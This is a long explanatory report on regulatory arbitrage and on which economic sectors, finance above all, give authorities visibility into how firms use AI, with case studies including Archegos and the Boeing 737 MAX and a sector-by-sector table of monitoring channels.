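# Regulatory arbitrage and the economic sectors where powerful AI is used unwatched

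## What is regulatory arbitrage, and when is a sector watched?

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that lighter rules apply to it while its economic substance stays the same. A company can do this by describing its product differently, running the business through another kind of legal entity, or moving it to another country. The practice is familiar from tax and banking, and it is relevant to artificial intelligence because governments watch some industries closely and others hardly at all. A bank needs a licence, files regular returns with a supervisor and must report payments that look criminal. A game studio or a cleaning business does little of this beyond filing a tax return. Someone who uses a powerful AI system in a less watched industry may be able to do so without any public body knowing. How much that matters depends on what authorities learn about each industry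 and how easily business moves between industries.

Legal writers usually start defining regulatory arbitrage from a 2010 article by the tax scholar Victor Fleischer. Its abstract, reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), describes parties who find a mismatch between what a deal does economically and how the rules treat it, then restructure the deal to save regulatory costs without changing its economics much. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) retells his standard example of a company that would be best governed if it incorporated in Delaware but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax. The choice makes sense as long as the tax saved exceeds the extra cost of the worse arrangement.

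According to Riles (2014), in *Managing Regulatory Arbitrage*, regulatory arbitrage is possible only if the two versions of an activity are close enough that customers will accept one for the other, and the difference in law is stable enough to repay the lawyers' fees. The gain can then last a long time, as an example in Partnoy (2019), *The Law of Two Prices*, shows. Suppose a financial institution that owns a $100 share must hold capital against it at a cost of 1 per cent, while a derivative contract with the same payoff carries a charge of half a per cent. The share costs $101 in all and the derivative $100.50. In an ordinary market, traders would close the gap by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. Trading cannot remove this 50-cent gap because it comes from the rule, so it lasts until the rule changes.

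Writers on financial regulation adopted the term "regulatory arbitrage" in the 1980s (Murray 2025, *White shoes in gray areas*) and have since broadened its meaning. Murray (2026, *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*) finds little agreement on what it covers and warns that using it for every kind of legal avoidance encourages the belief that all regulation is futile. That is a good reason to define the term narrowly.

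### Three forms

Relabelling changes a product's regulatory category without changing the firm or its location. Partnoy's derivative is one example. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) derives another from the text of the EU's AI Act, which treats education as a high-risk use and puts strict duties on AI systems built for it. General-purpose models carry fewer duties, so a firm could present its tutoring product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools and still reach the same pupils. This is a prediction, as Yew and colleagues had little documentation of firms avoiding the Act in practice. An amendment has since postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

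A firm can also change what kind of entity it is. The internet radio company Pandora bought a broadcast station to count as a mixed business and pay lower music royalties. The statute did not forbid the purchase, though its drafters were not thinking of internet companies. Pollman takes this case from the legal scholar Kristelia García.

Moving to another country can require only paperwork. Shortly before the EU's new data protection law took effect in 2018, Facebook changed its terms to make its US headquarters, instead of its Irish office, responsible for the data of 1.5 billion users. Pollman counts this as arbitrage because US privacy law was less strict.

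Firms often combine these forms. Riles describes an offshore investment company that sells Americans the same services as an investment bank. International capital rules don't cover it, both because it is abroad and because it is not legally a bank. In *Addressing Regulatory Arbitrage in the AI Supply Chain*, Aguilar (2026) describes how the AI developer xAI installed gas turbines without air permits to power a supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee. When local protest forced it to seek permits for some of them, it expanded into neighboring Mississippi, where regulators at first classed its turbines as "temporary mobile engines", exempt from the standard permits. Environmental groups argue that a January 2026 federal rule requires permits, but the state's regulators dispute this, and the matter is in court.

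### Fraud, and activity that no rule covers

If the court sides with the environmental groups, xAI's use of its turbines will have broken the rules rather than avoided them. It is often hard to tell in advance which of the two a firm is doing. In principle, a firm that lies to a regulator or conceals who owns it breaks a rule, while a firm engaged in arbitrage follows the wording. Lawyers call conduct that might be either "avoision". Yew and colleagues include a strategy in their catalogue only if it obeys the letter of the law, defeats the law's purpose and pays. Arbitrage could well pay under the AI Act. They cite estimates that bringing some systems into compliance costs up to €400,000, which gives a firm reason to reduce its duties. The heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue, which gives it reason to do so without breaking the rules.

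Partnoy thinks scholars should stop calling arbitrage "perfectly legal" and ask what the decision-makers intended, and whether those decision-makers reasonably believed their transaction deserved the favourable treatment. Riles is less concerned about some arbitrage, because certain national differences, such as those in accounting traditions, protect nobody in particular and little is lost when traders work around them.

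A sector can go unwatched even if no firm moves into it to avoid oversight, because some activities are not covered by any rule. Every regulator has a perimeter, the legal line between the activities it oversees and those it does not. AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks of several steps, such as buying, selling or writing software, with little supervision. A studio that has always made games, and now uses AI agents to write them, was outside the perimeter before it adopted the agents. It did not arrange its business to avoid a rule, so closing loopholes would not bring it under oversight.

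Regulatory arbitrage is also less common than the number of legal gaps would suggest. Fleischer lists legal, business, professional, ethical and political constraints on the practice. Pollman adds that a company choosing a country for a lax rule must also accept that country's other laws, its investors and its supply of skilled workers, and that the public may turn against the company if it notices the manoeuvre.

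### Five ways an authority learns what a firm does

A monitoring regime is the set of channels through which an authority finds out what happens in a sector. The five main kinds differ considerably in who learns what and how soon.

| Kind | Who learns | What they learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The licensing authority | Who owns and runs the firm, and what it plans to offer | Before business starts, and again when owners or plans change |
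| Periodic reports | The supervisor; for listed companies, also the public | Totals that the firm has compiled, such as sales, debts and losses | At fixed dates, usually weeks after the period ends |
| Independent audit | The firm's owners and board, and a regulator where the law gives it access | Whether the accounts or controls match the evidence the auditor sampled | Usually once a year, months after the events |
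| Transaction surveillance | The bank's or exchange's own staff, then an authority if they pass on their suspicions | Single payments and trades | From seconds to weeks after the transaction |
| Incident reports | The authority for that sector | A harm or failure, and what the firm did about it | From hours to about a month after the firm notices |

Licensing is the only one of these channels that comes before the activity. In finance it is also fairly specific. *Regulating big techs in finance* (Carstens, Claessens and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which providers need licences for particular lines of business, so the authority knows from the start which services a firm means to sell. The other channels depend heavily on the firm. A bank decides which payments look odd enough for a suspicious activity report, the notice it must send when a transaction looks criminal. A manufacturer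 has to notice that its product hurt someone before it can report the injury.

A sector is watched when an authority routinely receives several of these kinds of information, without waiting for a complaint. The general law still applies in an unwatched sector. Firms file tax returns, and police and courts can demand their records, but an official needs some reason to ask.

A firm with a supervisor on paper can also go unwatched. In 2008, trades by a London office of the American insurer AIG brought the group close to failure and put $182 billion of US taxpayers' money at risk. One US agency was nominally responsible for the unit. Riles reports that the agency's director at the time later compared that responsibility to "a gnat on an elephant". The French regulator that had accepted the arrangement denied having any authority of its own.

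### Rules for firms and rules for activities

Much depends on whether a rule applies to a firm or to an activity. Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022) draw this distinction for financial stability rules in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*. A bank's capital requirement is entity-based. It sets the bank's own funds against the riskiness of its lending, so the supervisor has to look across the balance sheet. Technical standards for payments are activity-based if they apply to the payment service regardless of the provider's other business.

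Regulatory arbitrage can arise when a rule about an activity binds only one kind of firm. A limit on how much people may borrow against the value of a house is a rule about mortgage lending, but in practice it may apply only to banks. Other lenders can then make the loans that banks may not, which Borio and colleagues identify as an opening for arbitrage.

Firm-based rules generally let an authority monitor every company in a category broadly, but not a company outside it that does the same work. Activity-based rules cover the work whoever does it, but each rule shows only part of what a company does. An AI agent that trades, writes software and rents servers for one owner would leave a small trace under several such rules, and no single authority would have reason to put the traces together. Borio and colleagues see a similar problem with large technology companies that offer payments. They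 would start with activity-based rules but add firm-based ones, because the failure of one such company could disrupt many services at once.

### Money, conduct and the AI itself

An authority can use any of the five channels to watch a firm's money, its conduct or its AI. Money covers payments, profits, debts and owners. Conduct covers how the firm treats its customers and whether its products are safe. Watching the AI would mean knowing what system the firm runs, how much computing power it runs on, and what it may do without a person's approval. Being good at watching one of these does little to help an authority watch the others. For example, a bank's quarterly return lists its loans and losses, and the figures would look the same whether clerks or AI agents had approved the loans.

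Governments that have begun to watch the AI itself mostly do so where companies build it. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count seven places where a law can intervene, including chip makers, cloud providers, model developers, businesses that deploy AI, and the people who use it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on the most advanced models should cover large developers as companies rather than particular models or uses. California and New York have put transparency and safety duties on such developers (Hoover Institution, 2026), and the advocacy group ARI (2026) counts three states with such laws. ARI also reports that the federal government regularly prevents the release of advanced models, using unspecified criteria.

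Regulators can also track compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Caputo (2025) points out that they can tell which companies are scaling up their training by tracking the resources this takes. Such tracking gives much weaker evidence of how customers in other industries use large models than of who builds them.

Rules aimed at AI also cover only some systems. The EU AI Act applies to machine-based systems that work with some autonomy. Yew and colleagues suggest that a firm might place a person between the system and its effects, then argue that the system only advises a human decision-maker. People tend to rely too much on such advice, so the system could fall outside the Act while posing much the same risk.

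### One assistant under four labels

Suppose a US company builds an AI assistant that talks with people about their worries, remembers what they tell it and suggests what to do next. The company can sell it in four ways.

As a bank's adviser, the assistant helps customers decide how to save and invest. During an examination, the bank's supervisor (the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, for a national bank) can ask how the bank tested the assistant and what is in its contract with the assistant's maker. If the bank's brokerage or advisory arm gives the investment advice, the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees that arm. Neither regulator would normally approve the assistant before customers used it; they would learn of it afterwards, as one part of a business they already supervise.

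If the assistant is sold as a treatment for depression, it is a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration would generally see evidence on the product itself before it went on sale. After that, the maker would have to report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, usually within 30 days. Of the four labels, this one puts the AI under the closest oversight. But Yew and colleagues cite the argument that a firm can sometimes avoid device rules by having a medical professional review the software's output.

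Now the company drops the word "depression" and promises less stress and better sleep. The FDA's policy is to leave low-risk wellness products alone when their makers claim no more than that, so it would probably receive no information about the assistant. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue false advertising, usually after someone complains, and companies that hold health records outside the medical system must notify it of certain data breaches. The FTC would therefore learn of leaked conversations sooner than of bad advice. The new description is relabelling in the strict sense if the assistant still does what it did as a device, but not if the company has removed the treatment and so made a different product.

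The assistant needs no federal licence to play an innkeeper in a fantasy game, and no federal agency would routinely hear of it. An industry board gives the game an age rating, and the FTC enforces the law on children's data. Starting in July 2027, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots will require operators to report each year to a state suicide-prevention office. As passed, however, the law exempts game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm. An innkeeper who can talk a player through a bereavement would not be exempt, but the studio is the first to judge whether its innkeeper qualifies.

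## What do regulators see in finance?

Authorities watch finance more closely than almost any other industry, using all five channels of a monitoring regime. The records they collect were designed to describe money and the people responsible for it. Following one share trade and one payment through the rules shows how much these records also reveal about an AI system that makes the trade or payment.

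### An AI-driven trade

Suppose an investment firm in Paris uses an AI system to pick shares, and the system buys €2 million of stock in a German carmaker. The firm holds a licence under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets. The law classes this as algorithmic trading because a computer decides the timing, price or size of the firm's orders with little or no human involvement. The firm must tell its national regulator and the exchange's regulator that it does algorithmic trading.

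Before the first live order, the firm has to test that the algorithm behaves as intended, obeys the exchange's rules, does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. It runs these tests away from the live market and repeats them before any substantial change. It also needs limits that block orders with an absurd price or size, and a "kill" function that cancels all its outstanding orders at once. Every year the firm assesses its own systems and writes a validation report, which the regulator can ask to see.

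The firm reports the purchase itself by the end of the next working day. The standard EU report has 65 fields, including two that identify who in the firm made the investment decision and who carried it out. The firm can enter a code for an algorithm instead of a person in either field. The UK kept this system when it left the EU, but its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed a shorter report in November 2025.

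US rules put more of the work on brokers. Since 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required a broker to apply financial limits to every order that reaches an exchange through it, whether a person or a program produced the order. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, requires people who design trading algorithms at its member firms to register and pass an exam. Brokers report each order, change and cancellation to a central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, by the following morning. In both the US and Europe, brokers and exchanges also search orders for signs of manipulation.

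A European regulator can therefore find out that software chose the German shares, which is more than authorities learn about automated decisions in most industries. But the code in the report doesn't show whether the software is a simple formula or an AI agent that reads the news and writes its own trading strategies. The required tests cover the algorithm's effect on the market, so they would not show whether the same system also runs the firm's other businesses.

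The tests also work best on software that stays the same between them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user of an AI agent sets the goal while the agent chooses the means, and that the agent's behaviour can drift as it gains experience. The paper argues that regulation generally assumes a firm can foresee and control the risks of its activity, which becomes less true as agents make more of the decisions. An agent could change how it trades without anyone at the firm making the "substantial change" that calls for a new test.

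### A customer payment

Suppose a small US company sells furniture online and lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. When the company opens a bank account, the bank checks the company's identity. The bank normally also has to identify the beneficial owners, meaning each person who owns at least a quarter of the company and one person who controls it.

The agent then sends $40,000 to a workshop in Spain. The bank compares the names with sanctions lists and passes the sender's details along with the money. Its monitoring software compares the payment with the company's history and with known patterns of laundering. An employee looks into any alert, and most are closed at that stage. If the suspicion remains, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, usually within 30 days of detecting the facts that prompted it. The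 bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report. US agencies clarified in October 2025 that a bank does not have to document a decision not to file, so an outsider may be unable to work out why the bank dropped an alert.

UK banks report to the National Crime Agency. They can also ask for the agency's consent before making a suspicious payment, which gives the authorities a chance to stop it. EU banks report to a national financial intelligence unit. In the US, the UK and the EU, auditors or other independent testers check the bank's controls, and supervisors then review their work. Procedures in force since February 2026 let examiners at the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) rely more heavily on satisfactory independent testing at banks with up to $30 billion in assets, according to *OCC Continues to Reform Community Bank Supervision and Examination*. The OCC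 has also stopped an annual collection of money-laundering risk data from some of these banks.

None of these records has to state that an AI agent ordered the payment, so a payment by the agent can look identical to one by the furniture company's bookkeeper. The bank knows whose account it is and treats the instruction as the company's own. According to *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review written for the FCA, payment rules are still based on the assumption that a human approves each transaction. Payment firms are developing digital tokens that would identify the agent, the customer's consent and the transaction. If these were widely used, banks could count the payments that agents make.

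### Validating the models

Model validation is the part of bank supervision closest to an inspection of the AI itself. From 2011, US banks followed guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Banks were expected to keep an inventory of their models, have someone other than the developers test each one, and continue comparing its results with actual outcomes. Examiners could criticise a bank that fell short.

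The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises the new text, which defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A credit-scoring formula fits that definition. The agencies excluded generative AI (which produces text, code or images) and AI agents because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on managing the models banks use against money laundering.

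The federal guidance on models covers an older statistical model that scores loan applicants but not an AI agent that reads the applications and decides. Banks must still manage the agent's risks under their general duties. In May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said she expected other risk-management and governance practices to support the use of such systems, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported that by June examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations.

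More detailed questions followed in the autumn. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In November the OCC (2026) gave its own examiners a framework for generative AI and agents, which it now calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. The framework has 16 components, including the actions an agent may take, who supervises it and how the bank would recover if it failed. It ranks risk by consequences more than by sophistication, so a simple program that can start payments may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. That is a sensible way to decide where to look, and the framework would give examiners much of the information missing from the trade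 and payment records.

However, the OCC's framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, and examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Examiners have also lost some of their power to press a bank about its answers. In August the OCC (2026) and the FDIC issued a joint rule limiting when they may call a practice unsafe or send a bank a formal criticism. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap policies that make such criticism harder to issue, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks. In September, Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reported that state attorneys general want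 Congress to go further than the federal agencies have.

Britain has kept firmer expectations for banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital. Principles from the Bank of England's supervisory arm, in force since May 2024, apply to those banks' AI models. The EU's AI Act classes systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk and will impose strict requirements on them once the postponed provisions take effect. It does not class share-trading systems as high-risk, and it specifically exempts tools that detect financial fraud. In the US, the SEC proposed a rule in 2023 on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use AI and similar tools to influence investors, then withdrew it in June 2025.

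### What supervisors know about AI

In early 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, asked its members how much supervisors learn about AI across the whole sector. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (FSB, 2025) reports the results, based on 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation.

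A large majority of the responding authorities collect some data on AI adoption, most commonly through surveys. Firms can usually choose whether to take part, and most authorities ask on an ad hoc basis. Fewer than half collect the data every year, and none do so more often. Somewhat more than a third of those with supervisory powers include AI-related reporting in their supervision, and several others discuss AI with firms informally.

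The answers are also hard to compare. Some authorities use the definition of AI from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, or from the EU's AI Act. Others have their own definition, and a few have none. Firms can also mean different things when they answer the same question. When banks buy a model and modify it, some report it as a third-party model and others as an internal one. An authority that wants to know how much banks depend on a few AI suppliers could get quite different totals depending on how the banks classify these models.

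Supervisors know least about risks that arise between firms. Few respondents collect data on whether AI systems at different firms might buy or sell at the same moment, and some have trouble monitoring AI suppliers because those companies fall outside financial regulation. The authorities that the FSB interviewed still prefer technology-neutral rules, which apply to an activity whatever tools a firm uses. Under such rules, a bank can't escape its duties by replacing a clerk with an AI agent, but the authority also has no automatic reason to ask which of them did the work.

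The survey is nearly two years old, and supervisors have become more active since. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. In July, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) had presented 12 practices for banks and other financial firms to follow when they adopt AI. The board intends them as a reference for directors and senior managers, not as an international standard.

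### Financial advice from outside the perimeter

Even perfect reporting by banks would not cover the AI tools people consult before dealing with a bank. About 26 per cent of UK consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, according to research for the Mills Review, which the FCA published in July 2026. Many do not realise they may have no formal route to compensation if the advice is bad.

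The UK regulates finance by activity. A company needs the FCA's authorisation to carry out a specified activity, such as giving personal investment advice, by way of business. Mills considers this basis broadly sound because the same test applies to any technology. General-purpose chatbots are a difficult case because a person can describe their savings, debts and plans and receive a tailored answer from a company that is not clearly carrying out a regulated activity. Authorised firms complained to the review that they are not allowed to offer comparable help as freely. They can make suggestions to groups of customers with common characteristics, but a recommendation based on one person's circumstances counts as regulated advice.

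Mills calls this a risk of regulatory arbitrage, although a chatbot that has always answered questions about money was never inside the regulatory perimeter, and neither was the game studio that takes up AI agents. Mills found no technology companies trying to make financial services a core business, but expects the commercial incentives to change. Paid placement or referral fees could turn a chatbot into something close to a broker before regulators adapt.

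The review recommends that the FCA examine the scale and effect of these tools within three to six months, then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to change the regulatory perimeter, or do neither. The FCA has responded cautiously so far. In October it urged AI providers to be clearer about the limits of their chatbots' financial guidance, and it is incorporating six of the review's recommendations into existing work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

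Mills also wants the FCA to use AI agents in its own supervision. Agents would sort firms' submissions, test the evidence in them and draft requests for more information, and human supervisors would still make the decisions. Other tools would search orders, prices and complaints across many firms in near real time. They could detect a fault in a widely used model even if its effect at each bank might be too small for any of them to act on. They would need a steady supply of structured data, and Slaughter and May, in *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, expects reporting to move from periodic returns towards continuous flows. The FCA could then see much more of the firms it already regulates, but it would still know little about a chatbot provider that didn't have to give it data. The perimeter review therefore matters more for the unwatched part of the economy.

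### Do suspicious activity reports work?

Banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports with FinCEN in its 2023 fiscal year, and about 872,000 with the UK's National Crime Agency in the year to March 2024. Estimates of how many prove useful vary with what the researchers count.

The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large US banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). At the banks that kept track, a median of 4 per cent of reports of suspicious activity led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities investigated about a tenth of such reports further. For *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the US Government Accountability Office surveyed investigative staff at six federal agencies instead of banks. More than 72 per cent had used reports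 filed under the anti-money-laundering law in their investigations between 2015 and 2018, though these also include reports of large cash transactions.

These findings are compatible. The 4 per cent figure understates use because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The 72 per cent figure counts people, so it includes any investigator who consulted even one report in four years. Together, the figures suggest that the reports are more useful for adding to a case once investigators have a name than for starting one.

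Authorities recover only a small share of criminal money. Europol's *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) estimated that EU authorities ultimately confiscated about 1.1 per cent of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) put the effect of anti-money-laundering policy on criminal finances at less than 0.1 per cent. Pol also estimated that firms spend more than a hundred times as much on compliance as authorities recover from criminals, and blamed a system that measures whether firms follow procedures rather than whether crime falls.

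Pol's percentage depends on a very rough estimate of total criminal income, which nobody can count directly. Measuring only recovered money also leaves out crimes that the controls deterred and convictions that the reports helped to secure. Levi, Reuter and Halliday had already argued in *Can the AML System Be Evaluated Without Better Data?* (2018) that governments don't collect the information needed to judge whether the system works. That objection undermines confident claims of success as much as Pol's claim of failure. Even if Pol's estimate were ten times too low, 99 per cent of criminal money would remain untouched, and it is difficult to argue from these figures that a bank account makes its owner's business visible to the state.

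### Archegos

Besides using suspicious activity reports to look for crime, financial regulators try to notice when one investor becomes large enough to endanger others. They failed to do so in March 2021 with Archegos Capital Management, a New York firm that managed the fortune of one man, Bill Hwang. His previous fund had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012 in an insider trading case. US law exempts firms like Archegos, known as family offices, from registering as investment advisers because they have no outside clients to protect. Archegos therefore did not file the confidential reports on borrowing and investments that hedge fund advisers send to the SEC.

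Hwang built the largest positions through total return swaps. Under these contracts, a bank pays the client any gain on a share, and the client pays the bank any loss plus a fee. The client puts down only a deposit, called margin. The bank usually buys the shares itself to cover its obligation, so public filings list the bank as their owner. Investors must normally disclose a stake of more than 5 per cent in a listed US company, but swaps settled in cash generally did not count towards that threshold.

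According to US prosecutors, Archegos's own capital grew from about $1.5 billion to $35 billion in a year, and its total positions from $10 billion to $160 billion. It concentrated on a few companies. At one point its exposure to the media company ViacomCBS equalled more than half of the freely traded shares. Its purchases helped push prices up, and the paper profits gave it the margin to buy more.

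Archegos spread the swaps over many banks, including Credit Suisse, Nomura, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and UBS. Each bank knew its own contracts and could tell that Archegos was a large client, but had to rely on Archegos for information about its positions at other banks. Hwang's staff misled the banks about how concentrated the portfolio was and how quickly Archegos could sell it.

Archegos collapsed within a week. On 22 March ViacomCBS announced that it would sell new shares, and its share price fell by about 30 per cent over the next two days. The banks demanded more margin than Archegos had. On a joint call on the evening of 25 March, Archegos told them that it had $120 billion of positions left and only $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money, and asked them to hold off selling. Some banks sold huge blocks of shares the next day, and those that sold later took most of the losses.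 Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura nearly $3 billion. Together, the banks lost more than $10 billion.

Credit Suisse had enough information to protect itself. The *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), from the law firm Paul, Weiss's investigation for the bank's board, found that Archegos had repeatedly exceeded the bank's internal risk limits. Credit Suisse still accepted margin of only about 7.5 per cent on Archegos's swaps, and it earned less than $20 million a year from a client to which it had more than $20 billion of exposure. Although the bank had a direct financial interest in watching its client closely, its staff discussed the problem for months without forcing Archegos to reduce the positions.

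Each supervisor could examine the banks in its own charge, but Archegos's banks came under American, Swiss, Japanese, German and British authorities, and Credit Suisse had booked its Archegos swaps in London. No authority was responsible for adding up one client's positions across all of them. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison. The convictions rest partly on lies to the banks, but even if everyone at Archegos had told the truth, the exemption for family offices and the treatment of swaps in ownership filings would lawfully have kept much of the portfolio out of public view.

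Regulators have closed part of this gap. Since November 2021, US rules have required firms to report swaps on individual shares to data repositories that the SEC can consult. The SEC also proposed requiring investors to disclose very large swap positions publicly but never adopted the rule, and family offices still do not have to register as advisers. In Europe, dealers were already reporting such swaps before Archegos collapsed. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, later used those reports in *Leverage and Derivatives* (2022) to trace how Archegos's positions grew and became concentrated.

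## Which other sectors are watched, and which are not?

Few sectors outside finance have all five channels of a monitoring regime. Legislatures usually create an authority to control a particular danger, such as unsafe medicines or plane crashes, and the authority collects whatever information helps it do that. The table shows the result in the United States. It leaves out tax returns, listed companies' accounts and banks' checks on payments, which cover nearly every sector. Employment is found in every industry but has its own authorities.

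| Sector | Licensing | Periodic reports | Independent audit | Transaction surveillance | Incident reports | Routine records about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Banks, brokers, insurers | Quarterly or more often | Yearly | Payments and trades | Suspicious transactions, serious cyber incidents | Few; examiners ask individual banks |
| Health | Clinicians, hospitals, medical devices | Hospital costs | Hospital accreditation | Insurance claims, controlled drugs | Device deaths and injuries, data breaches | Public list of authorised AI devices |
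| Aviation | Aircraft designs, airlines, pilots | Traffic, finances, delays | Safety inspections | Flight tracking | Accidents, many equipment failures | Aircraft software, when the design needs approval |
| Energy | Nuclear plants, pipelines, many utilities | Output, prices, finances | Grid reliability audits | Wholesale power trades | Large outages, cyber attacks | None |
| Employment | Rare | Wages, every quarter | Bias audits of some hiring tools in New York City | None | Deaths and serious injuries at work | The New York City audits, which employers publish |
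| Education | Schools, colleges, school teachers | Enrolment, results | Use of federal money | Federal student aid | Campus crime | None |
| Property | Agents, appraisers | Rare | Rare | Deeds in public registers | None | None |
| Professional services | Lawyers, accountants, engineers | Rare | Peer review of accounting firms | Rare | Rare | Some courts ask whether lawyers used AI |
| Retail and advertising | Some goods, such as alcohol | Rare | Rare | Rare | Dangerous products | None |
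| Entertainment | Casinos, broadcasters | Casinos | Casinos | Casinos | Rare | Companion chatbots in California, from July 2027 |
| Hospitality and personal services | Food, alcohol, hairdressing | Rare | Hygiene inspections | None | Food poisoning outbreaks | None |
| Public administration | Not applicable | Budgets, spending | Inspectors general, congressional auditors | Federal payments | Major cyber incidents | Yearly public inventories of federal AI uses |

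The last column is the emptiest. An authority publishes a regular national list of AI systems only for medical devices and federal agencies. The FDA's list covers only devices it has authorised, so it leaves out a hospital's billing software, and the agencies' inventories leave out national security systems.

Some rows also combine businesses that authorities treat very differently. A casino needs a licence, must be audited and must report suspicious transactions, while a game studio faces none of these requirements. Lawyers and accountants need a licence to practise, but anyone can set up as a management consultant or run another company's office.

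### When an AI component fails

Medical devices and aviation come closest to having a system for detecting AI failures. Suppose a hospital uses software that looks for bleeding in brain scans and moves urgent cases to the top of the radiologist's list. The FDA authorised it before it went on sale, most likely because the maker showed that it was as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. The maker and the FDA may also have agreed in advance on certain future updates and the tests each must pass.

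The hospital then buys a new scanner. Its images look slightly different, and the software begins to miss bleeds. One patient's scan waits in the ordinary queue for hours, and the patient dies.

If staff suspect the software contributed to the death, the hospital must report it to the FDA and the maker within ten working days. The maker usually has 30 days to report to the FDA, but only five working days if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to other patients. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would probably kill or seriously injure someone. The FDA publishes these reports. If the maker corrects or withdraws the software to reduce a health risk, it must notify the FDA within ten working days. The FDA can order a recall if the maker will not act.

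All of this depends on someone connecting the death with the software. A busy night would explain the delay just as well, and the software gives no warning when it misses a bleed. The hospital could find the problem by regularly comparing the software's results with the radiologists' findings. Otherwise, the software's accuracy could fall for months before anyone had something to report.

Aviation relies less on one person's suspicion. Suppose an airliner has a landing aid that uses a neural network to find the runway in camera images, and it steers towards a parallel taxiway. The pilots take over and land safely. The airline must tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about failures that may endanger a flight within about four days, and the manufacturer must report certain dangerous defects within 24 hours of identifying them. The pilots can also send a confidential account to a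 reporting system run by NASA. The FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly, which gives pilots a reason to describe near misses.

After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board collects the flight recorders, which recorded what the aircraft did whether or not anyone suspected a fault. If investigators find a defect, the FAA can order every US operator of that model to repair or ground it.

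The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how well this works, and where it can fail. Software on the aircraft pushed the nose down when a single sensor wrongly indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. After the first crash, in October 2018, data from the flight recorder soon led investigators to the problem. The FAA sent airlines an emergency order within days, but the aircraft kept flying. A second crash in March 2019 brought the death toll to 346, and regulators around the world grounded the model. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff in charge of training requirements by misleading them about how the software worked. Licensing failed because the FAA depended on Boeing for information, while the recorders provided evidence that did not depend on the company's account.

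The Boeing software was a simple program, and engineers could work out from the recorded data why it had acted. A neural network's actions would be harder to explain, since the recorder would store its commands but not how it arrived at them. Aircraft software standards also require developers to trace code back to written requirements. That is hard to do for a system that learned its behaviour from examples, and this difficulty has largely kept such systems out of airliners' flight controls.

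Regulators watch AI in both industries because it is part of a product that could kill someone. A hospital's AI agent for negotiating with insurers and an airline's model for setting fares go through none of these steps. Even a closely watched sector may have no authority that examines the AI it uses to make money.

### What federal AI documents cover

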